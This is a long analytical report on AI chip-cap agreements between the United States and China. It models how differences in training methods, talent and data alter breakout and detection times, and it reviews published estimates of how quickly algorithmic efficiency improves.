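# Algorithms, Talent and Data as Hidden Advantages When States Hold Equal Numbers of AI Chips

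## What equal chip caps fix and what they leave open

A chip cap is a limit, set by international agreement, on the number of AI chips a state may hold or the computing capacity it may use. Most proposals for such caps come from people who think that advanced AI could escape human control or give small groups the means of mass killing. They want the United States and China, where most frontier development takes place, to restrain it jointly. An equal, verified cap is appealing because neither government could outbuild the other and each could check the other's number. But a state with more efficient training methods, better data or stronger researchers gets more from every chip, so even if two states have equal chips, one may be much closer to a capability that the agreement forbids.

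### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems of its day. It is built on a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers start with random values for these numbers and adjust them in stages, rather than choosing them by hand.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives an enormous body of text, usually with code and images, and predicts each next fragment. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model has a broad command of language and facts but is still poor at carrying out tasks. Reinforcement learning then gives it tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and strengthens the patterns that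 led to success. Engineers call this, along with all other training after the first stage, "post-training". In the last stage, when the model is used, or "inference", the parameters stay fixed and the chips only run the model. Inference also takes computing power, and a model often does better on a hard problem when it can compute for longer. A state under a chip cap would have to divide the same chips between training, inference and the experiments that lead to the next model.

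Chips supply the arithmetic, and algorithms determine how much a model learns from a given amount of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes among training methods the network's architecture, the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, the way software cuts text into pieces and spreads work over many chips, and the procedures for reinforcement learning. The list also includes the selection and generation of data. Data determines what a model can learn, and poor or repetitive text wastes compute. Researchers find the methods, decide which experiments should get scarce chips and notice when a large run is going wrong. Some of what they know has never been written down.

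### Physical and effective compute

The usual measure of computing work is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. The physical compute of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chips are commonly counted in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, so an inspector can add up chips of different makes. Scher and colleagues put an H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A run's physical compute is the number of chips multiplied by the theoretical speed of each, the running time, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice.

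Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and data, relative to a fixed baseline. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, its compute multiplier is 3. Suppose two states each hold 100,000 H100 equivalents and run them at half their theoretical speed. One state, the leader, has more efficient methods and a multiplier of 3, while the other, the follower, works at the baseline. Suppose the forbidden capability takes about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

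| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100 equivalents) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Physical compute in 100 days | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Compute multiplier | 3 | 1 |
| Effective compute in 100 days | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Time to the forbidden capability | 100 days | 300 days |

The bottom row is a simple case of breakout time, the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement. It should be compared with detection time, the time other parties need to notice the violation, plus the time they need to respond. If detection takes 150 days and a response another 50, the follower's rivals can stop it with 100 days to spare, while the leader's rivals act 100 days too late, even though the chip count is correct in both cases.

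If the leader in this example also had five times as many chips, it would need 20 days instead of 100. The cap removes that part of its advantage but leaves the factor of three. The gap would be harder to predict in a real contest, because a method's multiplier can change with the scale of the run and the follower may learn or copy something during its 300 days.

### Why proposals start from chips

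Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a finished model can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas computing operations are fairly easy to define and measure. Chips also suit a treaty because they are expensive, frontier training takes thousands of them, and few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the production process behind most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those plants depend on, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the specialized memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's growing domestic supply chain is the main exception to this concentration.

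Large stocks of chips are also hard to hide once they are running. The size and power draw of a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents make it easy to detect, and intelligence services can probably find sites down to around 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They also concede that registering the declared chips may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines its own registration and keeps a secret stock. "Verified equal numbers" is therefore a strong assumption, though inspectors can at least work towards it. Training methods are much harder to inspect, because a method may fit on a few pages or in one person's memory and can be copied without shipping goods or drawing power.

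### A detailed draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence, and dates from November 2025. It proposes a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China, each with a veto. Its central limits concern the size of training runs:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training. For models that existed before the agreement, and for any other post-training, the prohibition starts at 10^23.
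- Between 10^22 FLOP and the prohibited level, developers must report a run in advance, hand over the code and give supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors, physically present, must both approve it.
- Below 10^22 FLOP there is no oversight.

Any cluster with a capacity above 16 H100 equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be in a declared facility. States have 120 days to register these clusters and must update the register at least every 90 days. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running in a faster 8-bit format at half its theoretical speed, could reach the monitored range (10^22 operations) in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the prohibited range (10^24). That ceiling was low even when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues put near the state of the art of August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations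 to train.

The draft would let the coalition's council limit annual chip production, but it does not require the two states to hold the same number of chips. Like an equal chip cap, it sets the same physical limits for every party. Its limits count operations, and a party with better methods would get more capability from the same 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chip limits would fail on their own, because capabilities can still grow through better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip line would have to drop to about five H100 equivalents after one year, and to less than one after three, to give the same protection. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them. Progress can also come in jumps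 with little warning. According to the estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, or roughly two years of average progress. An approach to AI outside deep learning might need far less compute.

For these reasons the draft has a separate part that restricts research. The restrictions cover general training methods that would greatly raise capability or cut the compute required, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and more efficient chips. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques from an approved list. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, few enough that interviews and similar checks would be practical.

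The research pillar addresses the growth of the compute multiplier over time but does much less about the difference that exists on the day the agreement begins. A ban on new research leaves the leader with everything it already knows, and a state that has decided to break out will not confine itself to the approved list. Inspection might narrow the gap, since Chinese inspectors would see the code of American runs in the monitored range and American inspectors would see the code of Chinese runs. But that gives the leader a reason to keep its best methods out of declared runs or to refuse the agreement. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

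### Breakout time, from uranium to AI

Breakout time entered public debate through the Iranian nuclear programme. In the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. The other governments wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from having the material for a bomb. This could work even if they did not trust Iran's intentions, as long as they were confident that they could notice a dash for the bomb and react in less than a year.

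Scher and colleagues use the term for the time between when a group starts trying to build a superintelligence and when it succeeds. They consider lengthening this time by destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decide against it because they think monitoring is feasible and the chips have legitimate uses. Their estimate of the added time holds only if algorithms do not improve in the meantime.

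In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, a proposal for an enforceable AI pause revived the Iranian precedent as its main design rule. It would set the permitted level of capability so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the best permitted models would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The margin is deliberately wide, so that the actual time would probably be at least one year even if the estimate is badly off. If a more efficient method leaks, the authorities would shorten the list of permitted models or reduce the permitted number of chips.

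The analogy with uranium is weak in two places. A capable AI model helps its owners build the next one, so the final stage may go quickest, whereas a stock of enriched uranium does not speed up the centrifuges. Nobody knows how much effective compute a given dangerous capability takes, though physicists know how much material a bomb takes. The Iran deal's negotiators also had only one country's breakout time to estimate, while an equal chip cap gives two rivals different breakout times. The follower has most reason to worry about the shorter one, which depends on methods it cannot see.

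### Where the diplomacy stands

No chip cap exists, and talks between Washington and Beijing have not come close to one. Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on the subject (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The September summit produced two modest results: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (the White House prefers the term "super intelligence") and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

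The dialogue's agenda covers testing and communication. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on evaluating advanced models before release. According to the same report, Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

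The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how that would work. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported from the summit that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

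American chip policy currently works against equal numbers. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, that Chinese orders for it were few, and that China's own chip industry was probably many years behind. He also called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce still undecided.

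## A model of breakout time when chips are equal

In the earlier example of 100 and 300 days, neither state's methods improved while its chips ran. That is unrealistic for a breakout lasting many months, because researchers go on finding better methods in the meantime. The model below lets efficiency grow. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a published result, and it uses four quantities:

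- K is the physical compute a state can put into the forbidden project in a year. An equal chip cap gives both states the same K.
- A is the efficiency of the state's methods and data on the day it decides to break out.
- g is the rate at which that efficiency grows.
- E is the effective compute that the forbidden capability takes.

A times K is effective compute per year.

### From chips to months

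If efficiency stays fixed, a state gains AK of effective compute every year and AKT in T years. It reaches the capability when that total equals E, so

T = E/(AK).

If efficiency grows at rate g, it stands at A e^(gt) after t years. In a short stretch of time dt the chips perform K dt operations, worth AK e^(gt) dt at the efficiency of that day. Adding up these contributions from the start to time T gives

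AK (e^(gT) − 1)/g.

Setting this equal to E and rearranging gives e^(gT) = 1 + gE/(AK). Taking logarithms of both sides,

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gE/(AK)).

The term E/(AK) is the result of the first formula, which is how long the project would take with today's methods. Breakout time therefore depends on that duration and on how fast the methods improve.

Suppose that with fixed methods the follower would need 24 months and the leader, who is three times as efficient, would need 8. Now suppose both become 6 times as efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives 6-fold as its central estimate of the yearly fall in the compute a given capability requires. Then e^g = 6, so g = ln 6 = 1.79. For the follower, gE/(AK) is 1.79 × 2 years = 3.58. The natural logarithm of 1 + 3.58 is 1.52, and dividing by 1.79 gives 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. The same steps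 for the leader, starting from two thirds of a year, give 5.3 months.

If detection and response together take six months, rivals can stop the follower with four months to spare but are about three weeks too late to stop the leader.

Progress in methods shortens the follower's project by almost 14 months and the leader's by less than three, because the follower's project runs longer and does more of its computing with improved methods. As a result, the leader's threefold advantage in efficiency gives it less than a twofold advantage in time.

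### Why the gap has a ceiling

When both states improve at the same rate, the gap between their breakout times cannot exceed ln(3)/g, however hard the forbidden capability is. Suppose the follower leaves its chips idle until its methods are as good as the leader's were on the first day. Its efficiency has to triple, which takes ln(3)/g years, or 7.4 months at 6-fold yearly progress. It then needs the same 5.3 months the leader needed, so it finishes after 12.6 months. In reality the follower would use its chips during the wait and finish sooner, after 10.2 months.

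The algebra gives the same limit. If x is g times the leader's fixed-methods time, the gap is (1/g) ln((1 + 3x)/(1 + x)). The fraction inside the logarithm is always below 3 and approaches 3 only when the project is very long. A project that needs ten times the effective compute takes the follower 24.1 months and the leader 17.2, and the gap grows only from 4.9 months to 7.0.

The ceiling depends heavily on g, which nobody knows well. Ho and colleagues give a range from no progress to 50-fold a year, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The table holds the fixed-methods times at 24 and 8 months and varies only the rate.

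| Yearly gain in efficiency, both states | Follower (months) | Leader (months) | Gap (months) | Ceiling on the gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | No ceiling |
| 3-fold | 12.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| 6-fold | 10.2 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| 60-fold | 6.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Faster progress narrows the gap but also shortens both breakout times. When progress is 60-fold a year, the follower is only two and a half months behind, and its rivals have two weeks to stop it.

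### What a research freeze does

A freeze on research brings g close to zero. When x is small, ln(1 + x) is almost equal to x, so the second formula reduces to the first. The leader then keeps its full starting advantage, taking 8 months to the follower's 24. This is the worst case in the table for a follower that worries about losing a race after the agreement collapses.

Yet the freeze is also the only case in which detection and response that take six months are clearly fast enough to stop either state. A follower that mainly wants to be able to stop the leader should prefer the freeze, even though it makes the two states less equal.

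The 8-month figure depends on the leader's methods staying frozen during the breakout too. If a state breaking out immediately resumed research at its old pace, the times would again be 5.3 and 10.2 months. How close it came to that pace would depend on whether its research teams still existed. The freeze reliably keeps both times from shrinking while everyone complies.

Without a freeze on research, breakout times shrink quickly, because lawful research raises A every month and each later breakout starts from better methods. After one year of compliance at 6-fold progress, the follower could break out in 3.1 months and the leader in 1.2. The follower's time falls below the six-month line after about six months of compliance. Barnett likewise thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restriction on research. He expects this to be hard to verify, since a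 state may refuse inspectors access to classified programmes whether or not it has any.

A chip cap might slow research by itself, because researchers need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this effect, assuming that new ideas become harder to find and that experimental compute is the only input to research. Growth in efficiency then settles at a fixed proportion of growth in experimental compute, so if a cap holds that compute constant, g drifts towards zero without any ban. In a simple case of their formula, research adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year rather than the same percentage. Starting at the 6-fold pace, a state would be 2.8 times as efficient after a year instead of 6 times, and the two breakout times would be 12.4 and 5.6 months.

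The effect over the first year is therefore modest, and the leader still beats the six-month threshold. Barnett (2025) examined 36 past innovations in pretraining and similarly concluded that, in the near term, compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that compute is the only input. Whitfill and colleagues show that if research labour is also an input, its growth keeps efficiency rising, and AI systems that do research could supply that labour under a fixed compute cap.

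A freeze that banned new training methods but left states free to collect and improve data would not bring g to zero. Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### A head start and a faster pace

The factor of three is a head start worth a limited number of months, and if both states improve at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. A faster rate of improvement makes the ratio grow over time. Suppose the leader improves 12-fold a year and the follower 6-fold, perhaps because the leader has better AI research assistants. In an immediate breakout, the faster rate only shortens the leader's time from 5.3 months to 4.7.

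The difference in rates matters much more over a longer period. The ratio between the two efficiencies doubles every year, so it grows from three to twelve after two years of lawful research. The gap in arrival times also no longer has a ceiling and keeps widening as the capability gets harder. The leader now reaches the capability that takes ten times as much effective compute 10.3 months before the follower, compared with 7.0 months when the rates were equal. If the follower is the one improving 12-fold a year, it erases the leader's head start in 19 months.

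Negotiators of an agreement that lasts for years should therefore worry more about the difference in rates than about the head start on the first day. Unfortunately, the head start is easier to observe because it shows in existing models, whereas a difference in rates emerges only over time and may begin inside a laboratory.

### The closest published model

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a slightly different danger, in which a leader and a follower both pause and the follower secretly resumes work to overtake the leader's frozen models. The agreement protects the leader only if the violation is detected and acted on before the follower catches up. When the follower relies only on its own research, the catch-up time has the same logarithmic form as the formula above. The growth in Gan's model comes from compute, which doubles every six months during the pause. Because of diminishing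 returns, this doubles research capacity only once a year.

Because of that growth, the visible gap between the two countries stays the same while the time to react shrinks. In his main scenario, catch-up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A cap that fixed the number of chips would stop the time to react from shrinking in this way, but lawful improvements in efficiency would still shorten it, as the shrinking breakout times above show.

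Gan also calculates that when the two countries have equal compute, a follower six months behind needs 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal chips give the leader less warning, which is a reason for it to demand stricter inspection in return for accepting parity, or to refuse parity altogether.

The 12 months are an input to Gan's model, not a finding, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the other parameters. In the fitted model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from methods that spread from the leader, and 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would be enough to match the follower's own research. The 4.4-month case assumes that no methods spread and that the follower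 has the same research capacity as the leader.

### One efficiency number for all scales

The model uses a single value of A for each state, whatever the size of its training runs. Ho and colleagues make the same simplification. They note that efficiency might improve faster for runs of 10^25 FLOP than for runs of 10^21 FLOP, but say they lacked the data to test this.

Some evidence points against it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* discusses DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a restricted version of the H100. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on full H100s. DeepSeek-V3 benefited most from innovations that work best at large scale.

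If the leader's methods are of this kind, a factor of three measured on small runs could grow to six in a breakout. The leader would then need 3.1 months instead of 5.3. A strict limit on the size of lawful runs would make this surprise more likely, because neither state could test its methods at the scale where they matter most.

### A known threshold

Nobody knows the value of E. If it is a tenth of the figure in the example, the follower needs two months and the leader about three weeks. If it is ten times that figure, the follower needs 24 months and the leader 17. This uncertainty affects breakout time far more than the leader's threefold advantage does.

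Both states share this uncertainty, however. A mistake about E moves both breakout times in the same direction, and with equal rates the gap between them stays under 7.4 months throughout. The model is therefore better for comparing two states than for setting a safe cap. Barnett makes a related argument that the limit should be conservative because governments may be unable to recognise the point after which they can no longer restrain AI.

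If an approach outside deep learning succeeded, E would change too, and the efficiency of existing methods would poorly predict which state would reach breakout first.

### Compute that accumulates smoothly

Counting each FLOP at the efficiency available when it is performed assumes that a state can add every improvement to a training run already under way. Some improvements can be added partway through, such as better data for the later stages, but a new network architecture usually means starting again.

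The opposite assumption is that a state must fix its whole training recipe before training begins. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculate the best timing for such a choice. Waiting brings better methods but leaves less time to train, and the two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined annual growth rate from better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets. Under a chip cap, only the growth in algorithmic efficiency remains, so at 6-fold progress a year (g = ln 6) the best run lasts 6.7 months.

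The leader would then spend 1.2 months on research and 6.7 months on training, for a total of 7.9 months. The follower would spend 8.6 months on research and the same 6.7 months on training, for a total of 15.3 months. The gap equals the ceiling of 7.4 months because the follower starts training only once its methods have caught up with those the leader used.

Both totals are longer than six months, but much of the preparation may be invisible or even lawful. If inspectors monitor chips but not research, their six months begin only when the training run does. A violator can then do a little more research and train for less time. With a five-month run, the leader and the follower would each finish only about a week later than with the best plan, and either could finish before anyone stopped it.

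A state that uses half its chips for experiments or for serving its existing models has only half of K available for the forbidden run. But a government could stop those other uses once it decided to break out, so it is prudent to assume that all the chips go into the run.

### No stolen or shared methods

So far, the model has assumed that each state learns only from its own research. If the follower obtained all the leader's methods on the first day, both would need 5.3 months. If it obtained them three months into its breakout, its breakout time would fall from 10.2 months to 6.3. The follower would still be slower than the leader, but its rivals would have only about ten days to spare.

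Current estimates of how much would leak are guesses. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a commentary by a co-author of the AI Futures Project's scenario for an American and Chinese slowdown, compares three levels of secrecy. If states published all training code and algorithms, a secret project could use about 38 percent of the progress made under the agreement. The figure would fall to 24 percent if selected auditors saw the methods and passed on only what matters for safety, and to 7 percent if the auditors worked in near-complete isolation. These percentages include stolen models and assume that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute.

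Openness would narrow the gap between the two states, which may appeal to the follower, but it would also shorten the breakout time of anyone with hidden chips. Secrecy would lengthen that breakout time and preserve the leader's head start.

### A fixed detection time

Six months is also too precise, because inspectors might find a violation in the first week or miss it for years. Gan treats discovery as a chance event with a constant monthly probability. If we apply this to the example and assume that an effective response comes after six months on average, there is an 82 percent chance of stopping the follower before it finishes and a 58 percent chance of stopping the leader.

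So either state might be caught or escape. To have the same chance of catching each, inspectors would need to find violations almost twice as fast in the leader's territory as in the follower's. Because both states have the same number of chips, the leader might regard this stricter inspection as a penalty for being good at research.

### Evidence that would fix the numbers

Different kinds of evidence bear on each quantity, and some are much easier to collect than others.

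| Quantity | Evidence that would narrow it |
|---|---|
| Physical compute, K | Chip registers, power readings and records of how states divide chips between training, experiments and inference |
| Ratio of starting efficiencies | Lags between American and Chinese models of similar ability, corrected for chips; studies of where researchers work and who holds useful data |
| Growth rate, g | Long series of benchmark scores matched with training compute |
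| Difference in growth rates | Tests of how much AI systems speed up research when compute is fixed |
| Change of efficiency with scale | Experiments that train old and new methods at several sizes |
| Effective compute needed, E | Capability tests on models whose training compute is known |
| Detection and response time | Trial inspections and the record of earlier arms control, including the nuclear test ban |
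| Spread of methods | Cases of distillation and theft, and the time rivals take to adopt published methods |

If both states progress at the same rate g, a lag in methods of L years corresponds to an efficiency ratio of e^(gL). A lag of 7.4 months therefore means a factor of three if methods improve 6-fold a year, but only two if they improve 3-fold. Converting an observed lag into a compute multiplier, and then into a breakout time, requires an estimate of g.

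## Statistical estimates of how fast training methods improve

Nobody can observe g, the rate at which a state's methods improve, so researchers infer it from released models. For each model, they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of its training compute. If a 2025 model matches a 2023 model but took a tenth of the compute to train, better methods or data must have made up the difference.

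The usual regression relates a model's capability score C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

The slope k measures how much capability a developer gains by adding compute to an unchanged recipe. The term b represents the quality of the recipe, including the data, and rises over the years. If b rises by Δb in one year, a developer can reach the same C with k ln F lower by Δb, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The exponent Δb/k is the g of the breakout model.

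In practice, the effects of better training methods are hard to separate from those of more compute, because almost every new model has used both. The published studies differ mainly in how much of the improvement they attribute to each.

### Three-fold and six-fold progress

For some time the standard figure was 3-fold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, obtained it from 231 language models of the years 2012 to 2023. Instead of benchmark scores they used loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D. Their preferred version has the form

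L = P/N^α + Q/D^β,

where P, Q, α and β are constants. Progress enters the equation as if N and D grew by a fixed percentage every year without anyone adding parameters or text. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

The team compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well they predicted results for models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold fall per year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and the data end before developers began to train models to reason at length.

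*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the 6-fold rate in the breakout example, uses benchmarks instead. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models come close to full marks, so no single test covers the whole period. Ho and colleagues therefore used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty H, and the expected score is σ(s(C − H)), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 percent and s depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the scale can compare two models that have no test in common. The research group Epoch AI maintains an updated version of the scale, called the Epoch Capabilities Index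 (ECI).

Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. The only families with enough data were Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average slope, k, was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is 5.9, or roughly 6.

The headline figure of six-fold progress a year thus rests on twelve models from one company. Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold progress and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the team could not explain the difference. Other reasonable methods also give different estimates. If k is estimated from all models with known compute, progress is only 2.7-fold a year (95 percent interval 1.1 to 6.5). This is probably too low, because models with more compute also tend to have better methods, and k includes some of the effect of those methods. A regression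 on compute and date together gives 20-fold (7 to 40). Six-fold is in the middle of these estimates.

The estimate also depends on which models the researchers follow. The most capable models may lead because of heavy spending. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the models with the highest b, which are the most efficient of their time, the rate was 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40. This figure is arguably more relevant for two states with equal chips, since neither can get ahead by outspending the other.

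### The falling cost of repeating an achievement

Once one developer has reached a capability, others can usually reach it with fewer resources. They know it is possible, may know some of the methods, and can distil existing models or use them to write training data. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the resources needed to reach an existing capability fall.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability fell for models from 2023 to 2025. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft agreement. It uses compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, it fits a line through the first model to reach that level and every later model that did so with less compute than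 any earlier one. The line gives the yearly fall in compute. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds up.

Estimates for individual capability levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The steepest trend line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute, and the author concedes that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar approach and distrusted it. Their estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They pointed out that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. Carelessly extrapolating from that pair would give an improvement of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, per year.

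In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so the next model to match them would look like a breakthrough. The author reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16-fold, and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold.

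The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the figures too high, because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Reasoning models also move part of the cost from training to inference, where this method does not count it. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The commenter came close to this, expecting the cost of matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model, to fall about 13-fold in a year. Both consider 3-fold too low for catch-up.

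Price data suggest a slower rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate based on the cost of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. After correction for cheaper hardware, that cost fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. This evidence is indirect, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

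| Study | What became cheaper | Yearly fall | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining to a given loss | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Running an open-weight model at a given score | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, judged by the most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
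| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training, judged by the most efficient models | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Training to a level others have already reached | 16-fold or 57-fold | 2 to 200 (80%, around the author's own estimate of 20) |

If a state breaks out of a chip cap to pursue a forbidden capability, presumably no lawful model has that capability for it to copy, so the frontier rate is the better guide to its progress. The catch-up rate applies to capabilities that already exist. It determines how soon a third country or a hidden cluster could reproduce them, and how soon a fixed limit on training runs would stop preventing this. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in the MIRI draft after 2.6 years if training efficiency improves 6-fold a year, after 1.5 years at 20-fold and after 1.1 years at 60-fold.

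A follower also benefits from catch-up. But the measured rates do not show how fast it catches up, because they come from the most efficient model at each level, whoever made it.

### The loss curves of 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders had to work almost entirely from public benchmarks. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use the measure for shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the numbers give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

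*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the calculation. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next fragment of a text, then averages the results. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 40 percent for the correct fragment. A later model at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

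In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for a change in how fast pretraining loss falls. They fitted two straight lines to losses measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

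This does not mean that g has risen sevenfold, because loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods. OpenAI did not publish the training compute behind each point, though Raschka wished for a plot that showed it.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposed a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this view, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements all at once and then used compute that had been waiting for them. If that is right, the early line understates the underlying pace and the late line overstates it. Averaged over the four years, the fitted fall is about 0.05 a year, roughly double the early slope.

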